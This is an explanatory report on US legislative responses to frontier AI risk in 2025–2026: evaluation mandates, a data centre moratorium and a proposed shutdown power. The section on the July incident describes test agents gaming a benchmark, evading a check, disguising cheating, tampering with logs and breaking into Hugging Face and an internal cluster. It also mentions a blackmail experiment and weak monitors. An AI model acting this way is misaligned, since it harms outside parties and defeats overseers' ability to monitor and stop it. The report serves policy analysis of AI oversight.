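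Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. Its president, Brad Carson, said in a statement carried by FedScoop that if Silicon Valley is right and AI can supersede human intelligence, Congress has to "get serious about federal oversight". Companies would find it hard to tell Congress that no oversight is needed while telling investors that they are close to superhuman AI.

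Testing may miss what matters, as Anthropic's sleeper-agent research had shown. Daniel Ho of Stanford has argued that testing before release is important but insufficient, Biometric Update reported. He also wants companies to report harmful incidents after release so that the government can learn from them. The bill defines an adverse AI incident at length but does not require anyone to report one. Its supporters can answer that the yearly plan could recommend such a requirement, and that a flawed test is better than relying entirely on the developer. That is a fair defense of a first law, as long as nobody takes a clean test report as proof that a model is safe.

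### Training and internal use

A different criticism came from people who liked the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a member of its governance team called the bill "a big step in the right direction" but regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they started training a model or using it internally. The worry was that superintelligence would be dangerous before any customer had access to it. A system that can escape or sabotage its developer's work can do so from inside the developer's data centre, so a government test before release may come too late.

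The bill reaches further than MIRI's author acknowledged. Covered developers must participate whether or not they deploy anything, and the definition of a developer includes those starting a training run, so the Secretary could demand information about an unreleased model. But the author was right about the timing, because nobody has to tell the department that a training run is about to start or that a finished model is already in use inside the company. Officials would have to learn of the run or the model some other way before they could ask about it. It is also unclear whether the duty applies during training, because the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that it has no such system until the run passes that point.

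The bill's strongest sanction applies only when a company releases a model. A company that cooperates fully can keep training and using an unreleased model that alarms the testers. Preventing this would require a much stricter bill that included the power to stop a training run. Hawley and Blumenthal left that question open, since the plan for permanent oversight has to cover automated AI development and the monitoring of computing power.

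MIRI's author also wanted the plan to explain how the United States could be sure other countries were preventing or managing superintelligence. The author thought international agreements would probably be necessary, and that domestic testing would make American negotiators more credible. The bill mentions foreign adversaries only as people who might turn a model into a weapon. Adding a chapter on treaties to the plan would take little work, but opponents could easily attack it.

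### The cost to American firms

Opponents' main objection was that the bill would help China. Reason argued that compliance would take time and money developers could otherwise spend on "maintaining American AI dominance", and that the bill could set the country back in the global race. The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July, had similarly put innovation and removing barriers ahead of safety rules.

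When a reporter asked Hawley about AI legislation in 2026, he said, "It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly." He thought the country needed at least some way to track the national security risks, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The bill's text mostly supports his claim that it is modest. The threshold spares small developers unless they buy or heavily modify a very large model, and a bad test result does not block a release. Reason's estimate of the burden also depends partly on the magazine's belief that developers would need approval.

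Delay is the stronger part of the objection. The bill sets no deadline for the department's tests and, as Coyle pointed out, provides no new money. A short-staffed programme that spent a month on each model would handicap companies that release new models every few months. Hawley and Blumenthal could have addressed this by adding a time limit and a budget.

The bill would apply to any developer that offers an advanced system to American users, including Chinese companies. But the government would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company that had no American office and posted its model online, so the burden would fall more reliably on American firms.

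In April 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where both Ball and Hammond worked, raised a more specific danger. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) addressed a larger draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that contained essentially the same programme. A model's weights can fit on a thumb drive and are among the things foreign spies most want, so requiring developers to share them with the government would create another place to steal them from. Hackers have breached the Energy Department before, breaking into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Coyle also worried that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing what it received, either voluntarily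 or in response to a freedom of information request.

Existing law addresses part of this concern, because agencies can withhold trade secrets and classified material from such requests. The department could also test a model on the developer's own computers without taking a copy of the weights. The bill permits this but doesn't require it. Hawley and Blumenthal could resolve much of the security objection by requiring it, with little loss to the testing.

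The Foundation for American Innovation agreed that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models. It wanted the work to stay at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers, and saw no reason to duplicate it elsewhere. The duplication is hard to defend, except that the Energy Department has more experience with nuclear secrets. But voluntary testing is less reliable, because a company can withdraw when the results become inconvenient.

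### In committee

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, where its prospects were poor. Neither sponsor sat on the committee, and its chairman, Ted Cruz, had introduced a bill that same month to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. In December, the American Institute of Physics tracker entry *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed Blumenthal as the only cosponsor and no action since the bill's introduction.

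Blackburn, who had ended the fight over the state-law moratorium in July 2025, became the second cosponsor in March 2026. Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal, she sat on the Commerce Committee and chaired one of its subcommittees. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), this might give the bill enough influence to get a hearing, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still showed the bill in committee, with cosponsors from only Connecticut and Tennessee. No House member appears to have introduced a matching bill.

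The week she signed on, Blackburn included the programme in a much larger proposal. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from her office, announced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that also covered children's safety, copyright, political bias in chatbots and data centres' electricity use. The announcement mentioned the evaluation programme but not the ban on deployment, which appears in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* along with the duty to participate and to supply information.

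A small bill can become law as part of a large package, but this package had little prospect of passing as it stood. It was a discussion draft, which a member circulates for comment before formally introducing a bill. Two days after its release, the White House published its own framework, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Blackburn had named her draft after the president and presented it as writing his executive order into law, but its testing rules were far stricter than anything he had requested.

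S. 2938 regained attention in September 2026, when Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it after several incidents with rogue AI agents, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By early December, attention had moved to newer bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI, all of which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. S. 2938 was not among them. The bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

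## January to June 2026: a data centre moratorium, a House roundtable and a letter from 35 members

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not have stopped companies from training more powerful models. On March 25, 2026, Bernie Sanders tried to slow them down by introducing the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which would halt construction of the data centres where they train and run AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill with him and introduced a House version on June 24.

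According to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, Sanders had endorsed a national moratorium in December 2025, probably before any other member of Congress. More than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, had called for one because they were worried about electricity bills and the climate. In a February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Sanders added that experts feared AI could soon become smarter than humans and "escape human control".

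### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban starting or continuing the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centres from the day of enactment. Work on half-finished sites would stop, while data centres already in operation could keep running without upgrades. The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site, whatever its purpose, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

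Twenty megawatts is small for frontier AI. OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, enough to run the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that ratio, a 20-megawatt site would run the equivalent of about 18,000 H100s, or 1% of OpenAI's total.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, which amounts to licensing. Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and make AI companies share their wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could veto them. Congress has argued over several of these matters for decades,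 so the moratorium could last a very long time. But a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions.

The export clause would require the Commerce Secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The United States has not passed those laws, and probably no other country has all of them. The clause would therefore cut off Britain and Japan as well as China from the day it took effect.

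### Danger to humanity, jobs and electricity bills

The bill mentions danger to humanity mostly in its findings, which explain why Congress is acting but impose no duties. They open with ten entries on technology leaders, six of them about jobs. Only one gives a chance of extinction, citing neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Later findings quote a 2023 open letter on whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and a call by Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

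The sections of the bill with legal force mention the danger once, in a requirement that federal reviewers ensure AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity". That phrase is listed after working families' health, privacy and civil rights. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), describes the export ban as applying to countries without protections against "existential risks", but the bill does not contain those words.

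The announcement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026) put more weight on survival. It called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity, and said the export ban would stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Sanders told reporters that leading scientists had warned him AI "could soon surpass human intelligence and operate independently, beyond our control" (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Ocasio-Cortez also spoke of "existential harm", but her examples were immigration surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

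By June the emphasis had shifted further. The March announcement had referred to "the future of humanity", but *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) referred to "long-term economic and social stability". Nine House Democrats cosponsored her bill. Any of them could have done so because of energy costs alone, so their support is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence.

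### Whether it would work as a pause

Some opponents of the bill had no doubt that it would work. "Pausing data centers is pausing AI," wrote Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*. There is some evidence for this. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how progress depends on computing power. They measured progress by "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power that developers used for research and training also grew exponentially. In the model, the two growth rates are proportional:

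future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth) × future computing growth

If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, under which growth slows from about 2028, and found that agents would reach month-long tasks in 2033 rather than 2029. A ban on construction would presumably slow growth much more than OpenAI forecasts.

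But the model assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments limits progress, and that extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for it. It therefore rules out recursive self-improvement through better software alone. If AI systems could keep finding better methods using existing chips, a ban on new data centres would not stop them.

The moratorium would also take time to have much effect, because the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world's supply froze when they had 20%, they could still grow fivefold by renting all the rest, which would take about 14 months at OpenAI's recent pace of fourfold growth a year. Other customers would not give up all their chips, so the real room for growth is smaller.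 Developers can also move chips from other work to training. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI suggested that this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total supply grew more slowly.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, suggested that a full year without construction might delay frontier AI by only months. That is plausible for the first year, but the post did not consider the ban on upgrades, which could make a longer moratorium much stricter. The bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, so "upgrading" probably includes replacing old chips with new ones. If so, companies could not install better chips even in their existing buildings.

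To pause AI development fully, a government would also have to control what companies do with the chips they already have. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a system that limits the computing power used in training. All large clusters of chips would be in monitored data centres, and governments would restrict research that could undermine the limits. S. 4214 would do none of this. It requires quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, noise and wages, but not on the models trained there. The bill would slow AI development, perhaps considerably after a year or two, but developers could keep training stronger models throughout.

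### Objections to the moratorium

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, argued in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that a moratorium might push construction abroad. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, but building continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

The export clause largely answers this objection, since a new data centre in Malaysia is of little use for frontier AI without American chips. One reader replied to Asterisk that, with the clause, the bill was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed, and accepted that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass. But Purser thought that demanding other countries adopt American labour and environmental priorities would waste America's lead in chips. This is a good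 point, because a government that fears superintelligence might accept safety rules in exchange for chips, but would have little reason to let Congress decide who works on its building sites.

The LessWrong post also objected that the bill would not slow China and called for a treaty banning superintelligence instead. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A moratorium would therefore affect most of the industry at first, but a long one would give Chinese companies time to catch up using their own chips.

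The industry objected that a moratorium would affect people who use data centres for things other than AI. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said it "risks rationing access to digital services", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). The 20-megawatt test does cover large sites that have nothing to do with frontier AI, but Congress could remove it and still cover the sites that matter most for superintelligence.

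People worried about superintelligence disagreed about whether the bill would help their cause. The LessWrong post warned that Republicans might come to see AI safety as left-wing environmentalism, which would make later bills harder to pass. Another of Asterisk's readers thought the bill could introduce people concerned about jobs or pollution to the larger danger of superintelligence. All of the bill's House cosponsors are Democrats, which supports the LessWrong post's view, although Republicans have joined campaigns against data centres in several states. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the bill "all but certain to fail". In September, Sanders proposed banning superintelligence itself.

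### The April roundtable and other hearings

On April 16, two House Oversight subcommittees held a joint roundtable, an informal discussion in which members could speak at any time. The subcommittees' chairs were Eric Burlison, who had compared AI to tractors the previous September, and William Timmons of South Carolina. Burlison opened by saying that America "can and must win" the competition with China, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). His prepared remarks did not mention losing control of AI.

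The seven guests included Mark Beall, who had warned the House about superintelligence in June 2025, and Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The others came from John Deere, the manufacturing company Divergent Technologies, the National Association of Manufacturers and two universities. No company that builds frontier models was represented.

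The members' worries had little to do with the roundtable's official theme. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the event, described the concerns that eight members raised.

| Member | What they raised |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (D-Virginia) | Federal workers giving sensitive government data to chatbots |
| William Timmons (R-South Carolina) | Pornography made with a real person's likeness |
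| John McGuire (R-Virginia) | AI stopping American forces from taking lethal action on "moral" grounds |
| Yassamin Ansari (D-Arizona) | AI in the war with Iran, energy use and the climate |
| Dave Min (D-California) | "A revolution" if Congress does not prepare for AI's effects on constituents |
| Maxwell Frost (D-Florida) | AI outpacing Congress, with disastrous results |
| Eli Crane (R-Arizona) | Humanity "engineering our own destruction" |
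| Eric Burlison (R-Missouri) | How congressional districts can attract AI firms |

Only Crane clearly asked about a threat to human survival, and he did not say whether he meant AI escaping control or people misusing it. McGuire's concern is close to loss of control, because commanders cannot reliably direct a system that overrules them. But he worried that AI would refuse to kill, whereas most warnings about loss of control are about AI doing harm that nobody ordered.

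Atkinson answered Crane, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because people need to know more about how the models work. *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (Atkinson, 2026) lists the backlash against data centres among the threats to American leadership. Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

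Other hearings in these months mostly dealt with subjects other than superintelligence and loss of control. In January, Democrats on the House Science Committee criticised Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, over the administration's campaign against AI regulation in the states and abroad, Tech Policy Press reported. A Senate Commerce subcommittee under Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, heard from a panel chosen to show AI's benefits in fields such as healthcare and robotics, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. On June 11, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed witnesses about chip sales to China and economic risks, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

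Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, describes a session that did address superintelligence directly. An expert speaking from Beijing said there was no scientific evidence that it could be made safe and no practical method for doing so. The summary gives this expert two different names, and it is unclear when the session took place or whether it was a formal hearing.

### The letter after Mythos

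Many members at the April roundtable were worried about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced nine days earlier and offered only to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, previously unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of these flaws still had no fix.

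On May 13, 35 House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letter, which the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026) published. Nineteen Republicans and 16 Democrats signed. (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which saw the letter first, had counted 32 signers.)

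The members made seven requests. Most were about finding and fixing software flaws before attackers could use them. They wanted a plan for handling large numbers of flaw reports, a list of the most critical software, help for operators of power grids and similar systems, and rules on which discoveries to keep secret. They also asked for a voluntary scheme to give trusted defenders early access to new models, and for advice on whether Congress needed to change the law. They requested a briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

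The letter never mentions superintelligence or loss of control. The dangers it describes come from people, such as Chinese spies who steal a model or criminals who use one to break into a bank. In one request that comes close to the subject, the members asked Cairncross to set up a process for spotting sudden jumps in ability, including in AI research and "successor model development", which would mean watching for signs of recursive self-improvement. Their stated reasons were that such a jump could make the theft of a model more dangerous and leave the government less time to respond.

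The letter did not mention loss of control, although two of its signers, Nathaniel Moran and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had raised it at the House hearing of June 2025. The letter was addressed to a cybersecurity official, and hacking was probably an easier subject for 35 members of both parties to agree on.

In a June letter to the administration, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention and that agencies should account for this risk in any voluntary testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Banks doubts that people yet know how to control very powerful AI, but he also wants America to build self-improving AI before China does.

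## July and August 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and lawmakers propose a shutdown power

The 35 House members who wrote to the White House in May were worried about spies and criminals using AI to hack. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the AI agents left the test and, without any person telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Two days later, two House members introduced a bill to let the government order an AI system shut down.

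### The break-in

The test gave the agents 898 hacking problems. OpenAI wanted to find the limits of the models' abilities, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. It meant the agents to work without internet access and mostly without contact with each other. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

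According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown security flaws, reached the internet and set up a message board to share what they learned. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

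The agents were trying to cheat. Of the problems they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed. They had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, and they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

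Some agents noted that the attack was wrong. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the group from moving private data.

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in. Its agents obtained Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers the next day. Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's first alert came on July 19, eight days after the agents got into the servers, and its staff connected the agents to the breach on July 20. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the people who later handled security problems in the test did not understand how far this had gone.

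Hugging Face said the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no sign they had altered the public models on its site, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece that Lieu's office republished, Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, had not broken out of anything, because a contractor had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked other companies during security testing. Three leading developers had the same kind of accident within months, so it is hard to dismiss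 the OpenAI case as one company's carelessness.

### How far people lost control

OpenAI failed to direct its agents, since hundreds of them left their assigned work to attack another company. Its attempt to correct them also failed, partly because it did not know what needed correcting. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal system. The security team wiped the message board while rebuilding the system, without realising the board's importance, and by July 8 the agents had made a new one.

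OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19 and later deactivated the prototype. The shutdown worked, and OpenAI's account mentions no resistance from the agents. The incident is best described as a temporary loss of control that ended once people noticed it. For more than a week nobody knew there was anything to shut down, so nobody learned whether the agents would have resisted during that time.

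The attack supports the claim that a system with almost any aim has reason to gather resources, which is one step in the argument that superintelligence would escape control. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The attack also counts against the sceptics' claim that people decide what an AI system can reach, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. But the sceptics can reasonably reply that OpenAI did not apply its ordinary safeguards to this test. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, it measured a more than hundredfold drop in attempts to compromise its systems, though some attempts remained.

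The incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence itself. The agents were skilled hackers with a narrow and rather foolish aim, and nothing published suggests that they were trying to keep themselves running. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that future models might make "real loss of control" possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, went further on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, giving her personal view that it might be the last warning people get. Sanders and Casar cited the incident in September when they proposed to ban superintelligence.

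Outside knowledge of the attack is also limited. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated agents' behaviour only from July 7 to 13, a period set by OpenAI, according to Greenblatt (2026), who works at Redwood. Their figures therefore leave out the early signs in May and June, and most of the week after July 13, when agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Legislators have to rely on OpenAI for information about those periods.

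### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23 Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Jack Clark about self-improving AI in 2025, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the government order them to use it. American law contained no such requirement, according to a BBC report posted on Lieu's website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

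The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also sell access to the technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this revenue test would exempt a new model for its first year, since it had no earnings the year before. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large models, and the Homeland Security Department could clarify this in its yearly updates to the definitions.

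The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an order, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The table compares the four kinds of covered incident with the July attack, setting aside for now an exemption for testing.

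| Trigger | Whether the July attack met it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging or interfering with an instruction to shut down | No: OpenAI's account mentions no resistance | – |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | No, on the known facts | – |
| Hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Probably: agents disguised their cheating and tried to tamper with logs | Between July 7 and 13 |
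| A "loss-of-control scenario" | Yes: agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended | By July 10 at the latest, and arguably in late May |

The last trigger, a loss-of-control scenario, is defined broadly as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts monitoring or gains access to its own weights. A system could meet this definition even if people could still switch it off immediately. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but would also have wide discretion over what counts as a loss of control.

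An order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down completely, as long as the step was proportionate to the incident. Lieu (2026) described shutdown as a last resort in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, but the legislation does not require officials to try a milder measure first. Officials must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the general rules, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement.

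A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

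Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million for other violations. Keeping a model running for 30 days after a shutdown order could bring a fine of up to $600 million. The Secretary could also choose to impose almost no fine, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a minimum fine instead of capping it. Lieu and Moran's bill also lets the Attorney General sue, and a rich company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

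### Applying the bill to July

The bill probably would not have allowed a shutdown order in July, because a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed this out early on. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), still presented the bill as a response to the attack.

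The explanation may be timing. The text Lieu posted is dated July 13, as Virtualization Review pointed out. That was three days before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight days before OpenAI said its models were behind it. The sponsors could not have known that the most prominent example of a rogue AI would come from a test.

The government could argue that the exemption stopped applying when the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to pass the test when they broke in. A company facing an emergency order would raise both points in court.

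Some exemption is justified, because without one the experiment in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive would have counted as a loss of control, and companies would have had a reason to run fewer such experiments. Lieu and Moran could solve the problem by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

The press release also said the bill addressed a second recent event. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models because the department considered their safeguards too weak. Lieu complained that officials had to improvise with a trade law under which they could only do nothing or force a worldwide shutdown. His bill would provide milder options, but only after an incident had occurred. In June the government was worried about what people might do with the models, so unless one of the models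 had already done something on the list, the Secretary could not have issued an order under the bill. The text mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when it describes the tools that companies should have ready.

Even with the testing exemption removed, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware on July 20, its report was due on August 4, more than two weeks after it began stopping the runs. If awareness instead began with the team that saw an agent on the internet in late May, the report would have been due by the middle of June, almost a month before the break-in, and officials might have asked why the tests were continuing. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act, from late June, would set a seven-day deadline.

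### Late orders and copied models

The July attack lasted as long as it did because OpenAI was not monitoring these tests. It already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on them. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an agent's work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it wants to make these pauses fully automatic.

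By comparison, a process in which one cabinet secretary consults another and the head of national intelligence is bound to be slow. The shutdown power would be more valuable against a company that knew about a problem and refused to stop, perhaps because its rivals had not stopped. In July, OpenAI stopped the tests without needing an order, and it later put its largest planned training run on hold.

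Companies and the government cannot stop an attack they do not detect. Anthropic tested its monitoring software on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The software missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The bill requires an off switch but does not require companies to monitor their models closely enough to know when to use it.

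Axios also objected that there is "no single plug to pull", because a powerful model runs on many machines at once. If all the machines belong to the developer or its suppliers, they can still stop the model on each one. But if the model has copied itself to computers that the developer cannot reach, the company would be unable to carry out the Secretary's order. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's published account does not suggest that they copied the models' weights there.

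The bill offers some protection against a model copying itself, because the model must first gain access to its own weights, and doing so without permission is already a trigger. That protection depends on someone noticing the access in time. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) also raised the worry that models may learn to get around the switch.

Lieu concedes part of this objection. In an August interview with CNBC, which his office republished as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the bill does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. He called them "a difficult problem", because the developer cannot fix or recall copies that other people hold, and he left open whether to include them in an alert system later. Neither he nor Moran appears to have explained what the government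 should do about a closed model that has copied itself. Lieu's general defence, that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", is fair. A power that works only while the developer still has the model is useful, because developers still have every closed model in ordinary use.

Reaching the copies would require control over computing hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, so a government could cut off a runaway system anywhere. Axios reported that versions of the technology exist, but that engineers would have to make them much harder to tamper with and countries with advanced chips would have to coordinate. Lieu and Moran's bill does not include any measure on this scale.

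The sharpest criticism of the bill came from people who think a kill switch would itself be dangerous. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, compared the bill to a 1993 government chip that encrypted phone calls but gave the authorities a way in. Researchers soon found a flaw in the chip. The comparison is technically weak, because a company that hosts a model can already turn it off and the bill does not require a new way in for the government. The article is more persuasive about foreign customers, who may not want to run banks or power grids on a system that a Washington official can shut down. The Trump administration was aware of this fear. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American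 technology.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, backed the bill, but its American director, Connor Leahy, said that "more work is needed" on the danger of extinction. Lieu told CNBC, "We don't slow down how they build their models." The bill would therefore not stop companies from building superintelligence, and members who wanted AI to advance quickly could support it. Mark Beall, the witness who had warned the House about superintelligence in 2025, endorsed the bill, comparing it to the brakes that let cars go fast.

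Support in the House grew slowly. Moran was the bill's only cosponsor until mid-September. By late October it had 12, and he and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida were the only Republicans among them, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill was still in committee. In November, after he was elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new members took office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

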